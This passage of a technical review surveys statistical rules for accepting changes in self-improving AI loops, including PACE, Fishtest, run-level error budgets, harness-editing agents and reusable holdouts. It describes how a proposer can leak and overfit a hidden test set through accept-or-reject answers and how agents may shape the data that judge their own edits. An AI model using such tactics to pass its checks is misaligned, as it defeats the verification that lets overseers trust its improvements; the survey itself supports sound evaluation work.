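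In the second experiment, no large gain was available, and the models sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which made scores noisier. ZayxShawn ran each setting three times.

| Model size | Changes per run, greedy | False share, greedy | Change in accuracy, greedy | Changes per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 |
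| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy acceptance therefore made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. It made 12 to 16 changes per run on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 67% to 93% of those were false. PACE made no changes on either set.

This is strong evidence that greedy acceptance keeps many useless changes, but only weak evidence that PACE can tell good changes from bad ones. If two versions disagree on 20% of 40 items, they produce only about eight discordant pairs, and PACE accepts the candidate only if it wins nearly all of them. A rule that strict would also reject most real improvements. The ordinary paired test also accepted fewer than one change per run, so the ability to stop early contributed little to the reduction in false acceptances.

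The damage from greedy acceptance is also uncertain. The smallest model lost an average of 4.9 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0, which gives a 95% interval from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 3. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in a preregistered test with eight new runs. Greedy loops with 16 items on Banking77 ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, with a standard error of 0.7.

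### When the guarantee fails

Hu and Tang point out that PACE's 5% limit, like that of McNemar's test, holds only for a single candidate chosen in advance and judged on fresh items. If a verifier picks the best of four useless candidates and then runs PACE on the same items it used to pick, the chance of a false acceptance can reach 20%, the sum of the four separate limits. Choosing the winner on one set of items and testing it on another restores the 5% limit.

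Reusing items over many rounds causes a subtler version of the same problem, because the proposer may adapt its changes to the failures it has seen on those items. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem does not cover this and relies on the experiments instead. The theorem also does not limit the total number of false acceptances over a run. Limiting that total requires an error budget across candidates.

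### Robot policies and the need for pairing

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* compares several acceptance rules in 200,000 simulated tests of robot policies (the programs that choose a robot's actions). The incumbent policy succeeded in 56.5% of episodes, and the verifier checked the results after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200. The second column shows how often each rule accepted a policy no better than the incumbent. The other two columns apply to a policy whose true success rate is 8 points higher.

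| Rule | False acceptance | Power | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test at every check | 16.1% | not reported | not reported |
| One check, requiring a gain of 12 points | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| E-process | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture sequential test | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The mixture test averages Wald's likelihood ratio over a range of possible gains instead of assuming a single one. It detected more of the real improvements than the plain e-process did, and used fewer episodes. Both tests had false acceptance rates far below the 5% allowed. Assuming independent outcomes, a single ordinary test after all 1,200 episodes would have had about 88% power if the episodes were split between the two policies, or 99% if each policy ran 1,200. The mixture test therefore had less power, but it stopped after 700 episodes on average.

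These error rates depend on pairing. In further simulations, evaluation difficulty varied. When it varied equally for both policies, the anytime-valid tests had false acceptance rates near 0.3%, compared with about 18.5% for repeated McNemar checks. When it varied for only one policy, false acceptance rates rose to between 11.8% and 50.5%, even with the e-process.

The e-process treats every episode as separate evidence. If one policy has a lucky evaluation, perhaps because its machine is less busy, all its episodes in that evaluation are a little more likely to succeed, and the e-process counts the same luck many times. Running both policies under the same conditions makes this luck cancel out.

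A lucky training run has the same effect when a verifier compares training recipes, so the verifier should bet on pairs of runs instead of test items. With PACE's bet, the verifier would need at least eight pairs of runs to accept a new recipe.

### Fishtest, a sequential verifier for chess

The open-source chess program Stockfish has used sequential testing for more than a decade. Contributors submit changes to Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play the changed program against the current one. The contributors are mostly people, but the acceptance step is the same as in a self-improving loop.

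According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest uses a generalised form of Wald's test that estimates unknown quantities, such as the share of draws, from the games. It measures gains in normalised Elo, in which one unit is about 0.003 standard deviations of a single game's result. The expected length of a test therefore depends only on the two hypotheses, not on how many games end in draws.

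A change normally has to pass two stages. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a first stage with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, and a second with 60 seconds plus 0.6. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the first stage tests a hypothesized gain of 0 against one of 2, and the second tests 0.5 against 2.5. For simplifications, which remove code, both stages test a loss of 1.75 against a gain of 0.25. Fishtest stops when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 or −2.94, the logarithms of 19 and 1/19.

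In each case the hypotheses are two units apart. If *g* is the true gain and *m* is the midpoint between the hypotheses, the chance of passing a stage is about 1/(1 + e^(−2.94(*g* − *m*))). The table assumes the same true gain at both speeds.

| True gain | Passes first stage | Passes second stage | Passes both | Passes both as a simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | almost never | 10% |
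| 0 | 5% | 1% | 0.06% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% | almost always |

Fishtest therefore almost never accepts useless code, but it usually accepts its removal. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) records an August 2026 change that passed the more lenient test even though it won 65,927 games and lost 65,943 in the second stage. The change was meant to find more checkmates, so it only had to avoid making the program weaker.

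A test of fixed size that distinguishes a gain of 0 from a gain of 2 with 5% error rates would need about 327,000 games. The sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if the true gain is 0 or 2, and about 262,000 if it is halfway between. Individual tests can run longer. A small speed improvement in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026) took 480,448 games to pass the first stage.

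Without pairing, these tests would take about twice as long. Some openings favour one side, so Fishtest analyses games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. Judging by the published counts, treating the games as pairs reduced the variance by 55% in the test with 480,448 games.

A change sometimes passes the first stage and fails the second. One change listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) passed the first stage after 134,144 games and failed the second after 75,360. It may have passed by luck, or it may help only in fast games. Developers included it anyway. According to the commit message, the engine found 3,437 checkmates in a set of test positions with the change, up from 3,337.

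Stockfish also limits extra chances to pass. Contributors must test each idea separately. They may combine and retest changes that narrowly failed, but only two at a time, and only trivial ones such as new values for constants. Fishtest checks statistically for computers whose results differ too much from the rest.

Most self-improving loops can't run hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but they may not need to detect such small gains. The Chessprogramming wiki recommends comparing 0 with 10 for weaker chess programs, where improvements tend to be larger. On the same scale, this takes about 1/25 as many games as comparing 0 with 2. A loop could likewise start with widely separated hypotheses and narrow the gap as the remaining improvements get smaller.

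## Limit false acceptances over a whole run

A loop that tests every candidate at the 5% level will accept useless changes if it runs for long enough. If the tests are independent, then after 14 useless candidates the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. After 100, the chance is 99.4%, and about five will have passed. To prevent this, the verifier has to set a limit on false acceptances for the whole run and work out each test's threshold from it.

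### Any false acceptance, or the share that are false

*Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) distinguishes two measures of false acceptances over a run. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false acceptance. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of acceptances that are false, where the fraction counts as zero if the loop accepts nothing.

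Suppose a run accepts 40 changes and two of them are useless. Under the familywise error rate, the whole run counts as a failure because it accepted at least one useless change. Under the false discovery rate, its error is 5%, the share of accepted changes that are useless. If every proposal is useless, the two rates are equal, because in any run that accepts a change, 100% of the accepted changes are useless.

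Wu and colleagues chose the familywise rate because an accepted edit stays in the system and later candidates build on it. Their argument is strongest when a bad edit would be hard to undo. If later changes can easily repair the damage, it may be better to accept a few useless edits to get more real improvements. Neither measure accounts for how much harm a false acceptance does.

### Divide one error budget among the tests

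To control the familywise rate, the verifier sets an error budget, such as 5%, and gives test number *k* an allowance α*ₖ*. The allowances must add up to no more than the budget. Statisticians call this alpha-spending. One schedule that works for any number of tests is

α*ₖ* = 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)],

which gives 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and 0.42% to the third. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), most terms cancel when the allowances are added. The total after *K* tests is 0.05 × *K*/(*K* + 1), which never reaches 5%.

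Wu and colleagues build a loop's acceptance step around such a budget. They call it a Statistical Gödel Machine, after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Their version replaces the proof with a statistical test:

1. Screen each proposal with a few measurements and drop the unpromising ones. Screening uses none of the error budget because it can't accept anything.
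2. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent and the details of the test.
3. Reserve the next allowance before seeing any results from the test.
4. Gather fresh evidence on both versions.
5. If the candidate passes at the reserved level, install exactly the version tested. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.
6. Record the result and treat the allowance as spent, even if the candidate failed.

The last step is essential because, if failed tests carried no penalty, the verifier could keep running tests at the 2.5% level and a useless candidate would eventually pass.

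The proof that this limits errors over the whole run is short. Let *Fₖ* be the event that test *k* makes a false acceptance. If the candidate is truly better, *Fₖ* can't happen. If it isn't, the probability of *Fₖ* is at most α*ₖ*, whatever happened earlier, because the verifier fixed the candidate and the test before gathering the evidence. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

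P(any false acceptance) ≤ P(*F*₁) + P(*F*₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ 0.05.

Each test must be valid given everything that came before it, which is harder to ensure when the loop reuses its test data. The tests don't have to be independent, and the proposer can learn from earlier results. If every test is valid in this sense and they all measure the same objective, there is at least a 95% probability that the incumbent's true score never falls during the run.

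### Later tests have less power

This guarantee requires each test to be stricter than the one before. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect for a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent. Their verifier checked an e-process after 32, 128 and 512 comparisons, then stopped. The fourth column of the table gives the power of the best possible test with at most 512 comparisons. The last column comes from the sample-size formula for an ordinary fixed-size test.

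| Test | Allowance | Power of the test used | Best possible power | Comparisons needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test, with no run-level budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% | 610 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% | 780 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% | 1,040 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% | 1,710 |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,330 |

By the tenth test, power has fallen from 28.7% to 4.6%. This is partly because the e-process uses bets of 20%, which are too large for a candidate that wins only 55% of comparisons. But no other test could do well with 512 comparisons. Wu and colleagues also tried a mixture of six bet sizes, but its power at the tenth test was only 1.7%.

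A moderate amount of extra evidence solves the problem. The tenth test needs 2.8 times as many comparisons as a test with no run-level budget, and the thousandth would need only about six times as many. Later improvements also tend to be smaller, which is a larger difficulty because halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it.

Wu and colleagues prove that a loop will eventually stop accepting changes, and so stop improving, if its allowances have a finite sum and no test uses more than a fixed number of win-or-lose comparisons, *N*. A good candidate is at most 2*ᴺ* times as likely to pass as a useless one, so if the allowances sum to 0.05, the expected number of acceptances is at most 0.05 × 2*ᴺ*. For 512 comparisons, that limit is far too large to predict when the loop will stop.

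If the number of tests is known in advance, the verifier can divide the budget equally. With 100 tests, each gets 0.05%. The schedule above gives more than that to the first nine tests and less to the other 91, so it suits a loop where most of the improvements are expected early.

The error allowances in an unlimited schedule must also add up to no more than the intended budget. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that the schedule 0.05/[2*k* ln²(*k* + 1)] adds up to about 8.5%, which is 1.69 times the intended 5%. Replacing the 2 with 3.39 brings the total down to 5%.

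### What the budget achieved in experiments

In a September 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a problem small enough that they knew every true score. The loop adjusted the settings of a program that approximates integrals, and a setting's score was the share of 36 integrals it got right to within 0.001. They simulated 2,000 runs with each rule.

| Rule | Runs with any false acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
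|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation, with no run-level budget | none observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | none observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |

With the run-level budget, confirmation eliminated the observed false acceptances but took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Without the budget, it did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. This experiment therefore supports confirming candidates on fresh evidence, but not dividing an error budget. When the required precision was 0.0001, screening alone produced no false acceptances, and confirmation added evaluations without improving the final score.

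The budget reduced false acceptances in a second set of simulations, where each run had 40 proposals and some had no effect. False acceptances occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with confirmation at 5% per test. The latter rate was low for 40 proposals because, on average, only about four changes with no effect passed screening in each run, and the test accepted about 1% of those rather than the permitted 5%. If it had accepted 5%, about 17% of runs would have included a false acceptance.

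Almost all the errors the budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, so preventing them did not raise the final score. The budget also blocked real improvements. When the larger improvements were worth 0.25 each, the loop accepted 5.0 improvements per run with the budget and 5.4 without it. When they were worth only 0.10, it accepted 0.3 with the budget and 1.3 without it, and its final score was about a quarter as high with the budget. In every setting, the budgeted loop scored lower and used more evaluations.

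Wu and colleagues also ran a real two-round training loop on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each round, they trained three copies of the incumbent image classifier for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data) at different learning rates. They chose the copy that did best on one set of images and confirmed it with 25,000 random draws from another.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
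|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection images | 11.69 points | 0.43 points |
| Gain on the confirmation images | 11.95 points | −0.02 points |
| Images only the candidate got right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Images only the incumbent got right | 954 | 405 |
| Allowance | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Decision | Accept | Keep the incumbent |

On 12,804 audit images, the accepted model scored 12.0 points above its predecessor. It beat a copy trained for the same time at the old learning rate by 8.6 points, so part of the 12.0-point gain came from longer training. The rejected model was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. Confirmation took about half a minute per round, compared with about 70 minutes to train the three copies. It is quick here because the loop keeps a trained model, not a training recipe. Two rounds are too few to measure how often the method makes mistakes, and an ordinary 5% test would have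 led to the same decisions.

The revision also corrects a result from the original 2025 paper, which reported that a change to the training settings raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, from 56.05% to 61.56%. That gain of 5.51 points had passed confirmation with 30 seeds, but when Wu and colleagues compared 30 matched pairs of runs, the gain was only 1.54 points. The larger figure was based on a different baseline. The original table lists exactly the same accuracy for the incumbent in the six-seed screening tests and the 30-seed confirmation, which suggests that the candidate's new runs were compared with an old incumbent score. An error budget can't correct for an unfair comparison, because its proof depends on each test being valid.

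### Get back some of the error budget

Tian and Ramdas describe a way to recycle allowances without weakening the familywise guarantee. Whenever the verifier accepts a candidate, it adds that test's allowance to the next test's scheduled allowance. With the schedule above, an acceptance at 2.5% raises the second allowance from 0.83% to 3.33%. If the second candidate also passes, the third allowance is 3.75%. After a failed test, the next allowance returns to its scheduled value.

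This is safe because if the accepted candidate was better, its test could not have produced a false acceptance, so its share of the budget is still available. If the candidate was not better, the run already contains a false acceptance, and further ones don't change the familywise rate. In Tian and Ramdas's simulations, recycling helped noticeably when the real effects came early in the sequence but hardly at all when they were spread evenly. Their more powerful method, ADDIS-Spending, also saves budget when many candidates are clearly worse than the incumbent. But it requires tests that are independent or depend only on recent ones, which may not be true in a loop that builds on its earlier results.

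A verifier that limits the false share can be more generous. It can keep the sum of all allowances so far below 0.05 × (1 + *R*), where *R* is the number of candidates accepted so far. Each acceptance then adds another 5% to the total budget. The expected number of false acceptances is at most the expected sum of the allowances, so

E[*V*] ≤ 0.05 × E[1 + *R*].

For example, the allowances may add up to 1 after 19 acceptances. This rule controls a ratio of averages, which differs slightly from the false discovery rate, an average of ratios. A loop can continue testing at useful levels as long as it keeps finding improvements, but it runs out of budget if it stops finding them.

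*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses a version of this rule in which only clear improvements earn more budget. Its tests also approve changes that are slightly worse in some respects, so if every approval earned budget, a manufacturer could build it up by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

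### How "not much worse" becomes much worse

A developer may want to accept a change that makes a system cheaper or simpler, as long as the system doesn't get much worse. A non-inferiority test accepts a candidate if there is strong evidence that any loss is smaller than a set margin. But if each accepted version becomes the standard for the next, small losses can add up, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. With a margin of one point, 20 correct decisions could lower the score by nearly 20 points.

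Feng and colleagues studied the problem after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting medical software change under rules approved in advance. They simulated diagnostic models scored on sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new model had to be better on one and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

In one simulation, every new model lowered one score by 2.5 points compared with the current model and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the score that fell alternated. Each pair of updates therefore lowered both scores by 1.25 points. A policy that tested each model at the 5% level against only the latest approved version made about nine updates, and both scores fell from about 79% to 72%.

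Comparing every model with the original also has a weakness, because it lets the system lose later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved and then alternately got worse and better. A system that compared them with the original approved 42 updates and ended at about 75%, while one that compared them with the latest version ended at 80%.

Feng and colleagues' stricter policy requires a new model to pass a comparison with every version approved so far. The verifier makes these comparisons from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It can use the full allowance for each comparison, because a model must pass all of them. This policy ended at about 78% in the first simulation and 80% in the second.

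The verifier also needs an error budget for the whole sequence of proposed models. If each test permanently uses up part of that budget, later models have almost no chance of approval. Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window and restore each test's share of the budget when the test leaves the window. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) cites this method as a reason strict error measures can be practical for long sequences. The guarantee is weaker, however, because a limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals per window of about 15 time points allows roughly 2.5 over 200 time points.

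Strict approval policies reduce performance the most when the proposed models are good. In a simulation where each new model was 4 points better than the last approved one, the average score over the run was about 75% with the strict policy, compared with 77% when testing against the latest version and 79% when approving everything. Feng and colleagues conclude that no policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

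These guarantees also assume that the data keep coming from the same population, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better model kept changing, their strict policy ended at 63%, while never updating would have ended at 77%.

### Guarantees for agents that edit their own harness

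Sengupta's SEA applies a run-level budget to an agent that edits its own harness (the instructions, tools and other code around a fixed language model). SEA's gate runs the old and new harness on the same tasks and calculates a lower limit for the gain. It then subtracts a correction in case the edit has changed the test data. The gate accepts an edit if the result is no worse than a small tolerated loss, so a series of accepted edits could cause the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues describe.

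The statistical tools in this gate have published proofs, but Sengupta does not prove that they remain valid when they are combined and the agent produces both the edits and much of the data used to judge them. The correction also depends on a number the user has to supply, which measures how sensitive the data are to an edit.

SEA's experiments provide little evidence about the gate. Sengupta ran the agent on 52 software bugs, once per configuration. It fixed 29 with all the self-improvement methods turned off and 36 with only the gate turned on. According to the logs, the gate accepted no edits in the gate-only run, so Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. The system can also keep a good bug fix produced by a rejected harness, which may have contributed. The full system ran without the gate, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other scheduled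 methods together. The full system fixed 34 bugs, and Sengupta credits the methods with the gain of five, although it is smaller than the gain of seven in the run where the gate accepted nothing.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger run-level result that covers the size of the improvement as well as its direction. Its rule compares the gain on tasks the agent currently fails with the possible loss on tasks it gets right. Suppose the agent fails 40% of the time and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the other 60%. In the worst case, that change lowers the overall score by 3 points, so gains on the failed tasks must raise it by more than 3 points plus a margin for measurement error.

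What remains after these deductions is the guaranteed gain, Δ*ₖ*. If the error allowances for all the steps add up to 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that the total true gain over the run is at least the sum of the Δ*ₖ* for the accepted changes. The proof adds probabilities in the same way as the proof for a Statistical Gödel Machine.

This rule stops working as the agent approaches a perfect score, because it treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, even if the candidate has made nothing worse. On pass/fail tasks, with a permitted change of 5 points and another 5 for measurement error, the rule can't accept any candidate once the agent succeeds about 90% of the time. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit with another rule that measures each candidate's actual losses. They also prove that, under any rule, halving the remaining gap to a perfect score at least doubles the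 minimum number of candidate runs in the worst case.

They tried a related rule on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A language model generated 288 proposed changes to an agent's harness in three ways. On separate audit tasks, about a third of the changes appeared to meet a target for improving failed tasks without altering results on the others too much. But only two passed validation, which used 48 tasks for each group of changes. One rejected change gained a measured 14.6 points from failed tasks, but the lower limit on that gain was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs on the audit tasks supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points, so validation had missed a real improvement.

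The share of good candidates is uncertain, because the results of three runs on 56 audit tasks could partly reflect luck. The target was also loose. It allowed an average change of 50 points on tasks the agent had been getting right. By Cai and colleagues' theorem, meeting that target would guarantee an overall improvement only for an agent that failed more than 90% of the time.

The main theorem also requires a fixed distribution of tasks and valid error limits at every step. An extension allows the tasks to change but subtracts the total change from the guaranteed gain. The theorem also does not guarantee that the loop will keep finding improvements. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which a correct first update leaves the agent unable to generate another acceptable one.

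## Keep held-out data useful when the loop reuses it

Most loops have only one small set of labelled items and score every candidate on it. This reuse can invalidate the tests that an error budget relies on, because earlier results influence what the proposer tries next, so later candidates are no longer independent of the items used to score them. The field that studies this problem, adaptive data analysis, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

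### How yes-or-no answers leak a test set

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions that the proposer never sees. The proposer writes 100 small programs, each of which answers yes or no by some arbitrary calculation on the question's text, which amounts to guessing. The verifier reports only whether each program got more than half the questions right.

About 46 of the programs will pass by luck, with an average of 54.3 correct answers. The proposer then writes one more program that answers each question by majority vote of those 46. On any test question, each of the 46 has a 54.3% chance of being right, so about 25 votes are correct on average, two more than half. The standard deviation is 3.4 votes, so the majority is right on about 72% of the test questions, but on only half of new ones. Starting with 25 random programs would give an apparent accuracy of about 61%, and starting with 400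 would give 88%.

The verifier returned only 100 yes-or-no results, without revealing any questions, correct answers or scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack and proves that with *k* guesses and *n* items it can inflate a score by order √(*k*/*n*). If all *k* programs had been fixed before the first result, the largest error would grow only as √((log *k*)/*n*). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the ordinary guarantee for a held-out set therefore gives no useful bound on the error once the number of adaptive queries reaches the number of items.

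A proposer is unlikely to run this attack on purpose. But a loop that combines many small edits, each kept because it scored well, can produce the same effect by accident.

### Count every history the loop could have had

If the proposer receives only accept-or-reject answers, its next candidate can depend on the test set only through those answers. Once everything else is fixed, including the proposer's random choices, each possible sequence of answers leads to one candidate. All these candidates could be listed before anyone looks at the test set, so an ordinary test is valid for each. The verifier can then divide its error budget among all the tests that could occur. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this argument for a procedure called SparseValidate, which stops after a set number of "yes" answers.

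A loop that tests one candidate in each of 100 rounds and stops after five acceptances could face about 79 million different tests, one for each combination of a round and the earlier rounds that had acceptances. Dividing a 5% error budget equally gives each test about 6 in 10 billion, but the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. With a variance of 0.1 per item, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would take about 12,000 items, reused in every round, compared with 1,550 for a single test at 5%. Without a limit on acceptances, it would take about 40,000. Using new items for each of the 100 tests, with the budget divided equally among them, would take about 427,000 in total.

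ZayxShawn argues that a larger test set only postpones the problem, because noise shrinks slowly as the set grows while comparisons keep accumulating. That is true of an endless run, but the calculation shows the delay can be long if the verifier reveals little.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, build a complete acceptance rule, called REUSE, on this principle. With *K* candidates per round, each test in round *t* after *p* acceptances gets an allowance of

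α/[*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ⁺¹],

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place *p* acceptances among the earlier rounds. The allowances for all possible tests add up to no more than α, even if nobody knows in advance how long the loop will run. REUSE spends part of each allowance on an exact McNemar test and the rest on a lower limit for the gain.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on loops in which a language model edited a program for classifying forest cover. They ran 30 seeds per method, and each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates each. With 2,000 reused items, keeping the best-scoring candidate produced 75 false acceptances, about 19% of its acceptances. REUSE produced none, and both methods improved true accuracy by 7.0 points. A rule that divided the budget equally among all 1,600 comparisons also avoided false acceptances but improved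 true accuracy by only 2.4 points.

REUSE's large advantage over the equal split is surprising. After its first acceptance, its threshold is usually the stricter of the two, so the threshold alone cannot explain the larger gain. Under the theory, REUSE can choose a single candidate on development data before testing it, and better candidates may explain the difference. The result is clearer evidence for restricting feedback than for this particular division of the budget.

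### Thresholdout, a reusable holdout

Thresholdout, also from Dwork and colleagues, returns scores as well as verdicts. It needs a development set that the proposer may study freely and a holdout set that it may not see. For each candidate, the verifier follows these steps:

1. Set a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget *B* for disagreements between the two sets.
2. Calculate the candidate's average score on each set.
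3. If the averages differ by less than the tolerance plus a small random amount, report the development score.
4. Otherwise, report the holdout score plus random noise, and reduce *B* by one.
5. Stop answering when *B* reaches zero.

When the two scores agree, the proposer gets almost no information about the holdout set. The noise provides differential privacy, which means that changing any single item would barely alter the probability of any answer. This prevents the proposer from fitting its candidates to individual items.

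The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − β, all *m* answers are within τ of the true scores until the proposer has overfitted the development set *B* times. The required size of the holdout set is of order

(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}.

The required holdout size depends on the number of queries only through logarithms, so the verifier can answer a great many queries if few reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are large. With 100 queries, a budget of 10 disagreements, an error of 10 points and 95% confidence, they give a holdout set of about 14 million items. For 100 candidates fixed in advance, 415 items would be enough for the same error and confidence.

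Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use. Their experiments used 10,000 holdout items, a tolerance of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01. In the first, they generated 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels, kept those whose correlations agreed on the development and holdout sets, and built a classifier from the strongest 500. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting. In a second experiment, where 20 variables carried a weak signal, Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

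An autonomous loop could apply Thresholdout to the paired difference in score between the candidate and the incumbent, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It would have to hide the exact holdout scores from the proposer, including those in its logs, and get a new holdout set when the budget ran out. The budget could run out quickly, because a proposer that edits a system in response to its failures on a small development set will often overfit that set.

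### The Ladder, which reports only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions on Kaggle, a platform where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. The Ladder keeps one reported best score and a margin η. For each submission:

1. Calculate the new score.
2. If it beats the reported best by more than η, round it to a multiple of η and report it as the new best.
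3. Otherwise, repeat the old best.

A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, so few answers in the history give new information. With a suitable margin η, counting the possible histories bounds the error in the best score at order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* held-out items. For 100 submissions, an error of at most 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the published bound requires about 34,000 items. The Thresholdout proof requires far more, partly because the Ladder doesn't promise an accurate score for every submission.

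A second version of the Ladder automatically sets its margin to one standard error of the paired difference from the previous best. Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random submissions on a set of 4,000 labels. Kaggle's usual scoring became strongly biased, while the Ladder's best score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest random submission. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle.

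To use the Ladder, a loop would store the incumbent's result on every item and reveal nothing about a rejected candidate's score to the proposer. The proposer would need a separate set of items to study failures. One standard error is a lenient margin, since a candidate that offers no real improvement passes about 16% of the time when the incumbent's score is accurate. The Ladder mainly keeps the reported best score accurate, so a loop that must also limit false acceptances needs a stricter test.

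*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant controls. Parallel proposers that share their findings should therefore share one Ladder.

### A lucky incumbent acts as a hidden threshold

A greedy loop that keeps the incumbent's old score accidentally sets a margin that new candidates must beat. Suppose the incumbent is the luckiest of 20 equally good versions, and measurement errors are independent with standard deviation σ. Its score is then 1.87σ too high on average. The next candidate that is no better has a 1 in 21 chance of beating that score, so greedy acceptance behaves like a significance test at just under the 5% level.

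The incumbent's lucky score also blocks real improvements. A candidate that is truly better by σ would beat this incumbent only 22% of the time, compared with 76% if the verifier took fresh measurements of both. When a system gives fixed answers to fixed items, rerunning it returns the same score, so only new items can remove the luck.

In the Ladder experiment, the same effect limited the attack, because only about log *k* of the *k* random submissions set a new record, and only those revealed anything useful. But this hidden threshold depends on how lucky the incumbent's score was, and it disappears when a large real improvement replaces the incumbent without a lucky score, so an explicit margin is more dependable.

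### Separate, fresh, rotating and locked sets

Four simpler designs divide or replace the data instead of adding noise or correcting for every history.

| Design | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One set to steer the search, another to confirm its choices | Luck on the steering items deciding what the loop keeps | Each verdict reveals a little about the confirmation set |
| New items in every round | Any dependence on earlier rounds | The cost of labelling, and ordinary errors from repeated testing |
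| Several sets used in rotation | An incumbent's luck on one set blocking candidates on the next | Smaller, noisier sets, and old dependence when a set returns |
| A locked audit set | Any influence of the search on the final measurement | No help with decisions during the run |

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a small separate set can help. A language model rewrote programs that describe scheduling and other combinatorial problems, trying to make them faster to solve. Each of 240 runs made 100 attempts, guided by eight training instances. At the end of each run, the verifier used eight validation instances to compare the original program with every version that had beaten all earlier ones on the training instances, and returned the fastest.

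For all ten search strategies, this gave a better average speedup on 16 test instances than returning the last training record. In 67 runs, the verifier returned the original program. Of the 173 rewritten programs it returned, 144 were faster on the test instances. Besides rewrites that had looked better by chance, validation caught some that worked on small training instances but timed out on larger ones. The loop used the validation set only after the search, so its results could not influence later proposals.

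In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that research agents should always separate the signal that guides a search from the evidence that certifies its results. They cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, in which agents submitted the solution with the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain overstates the loss from validation errors, because choosing the best test score also favors solutions that scored well by luck. Their proposed validator returns only a verdict, but repeated verdicts also leak information.

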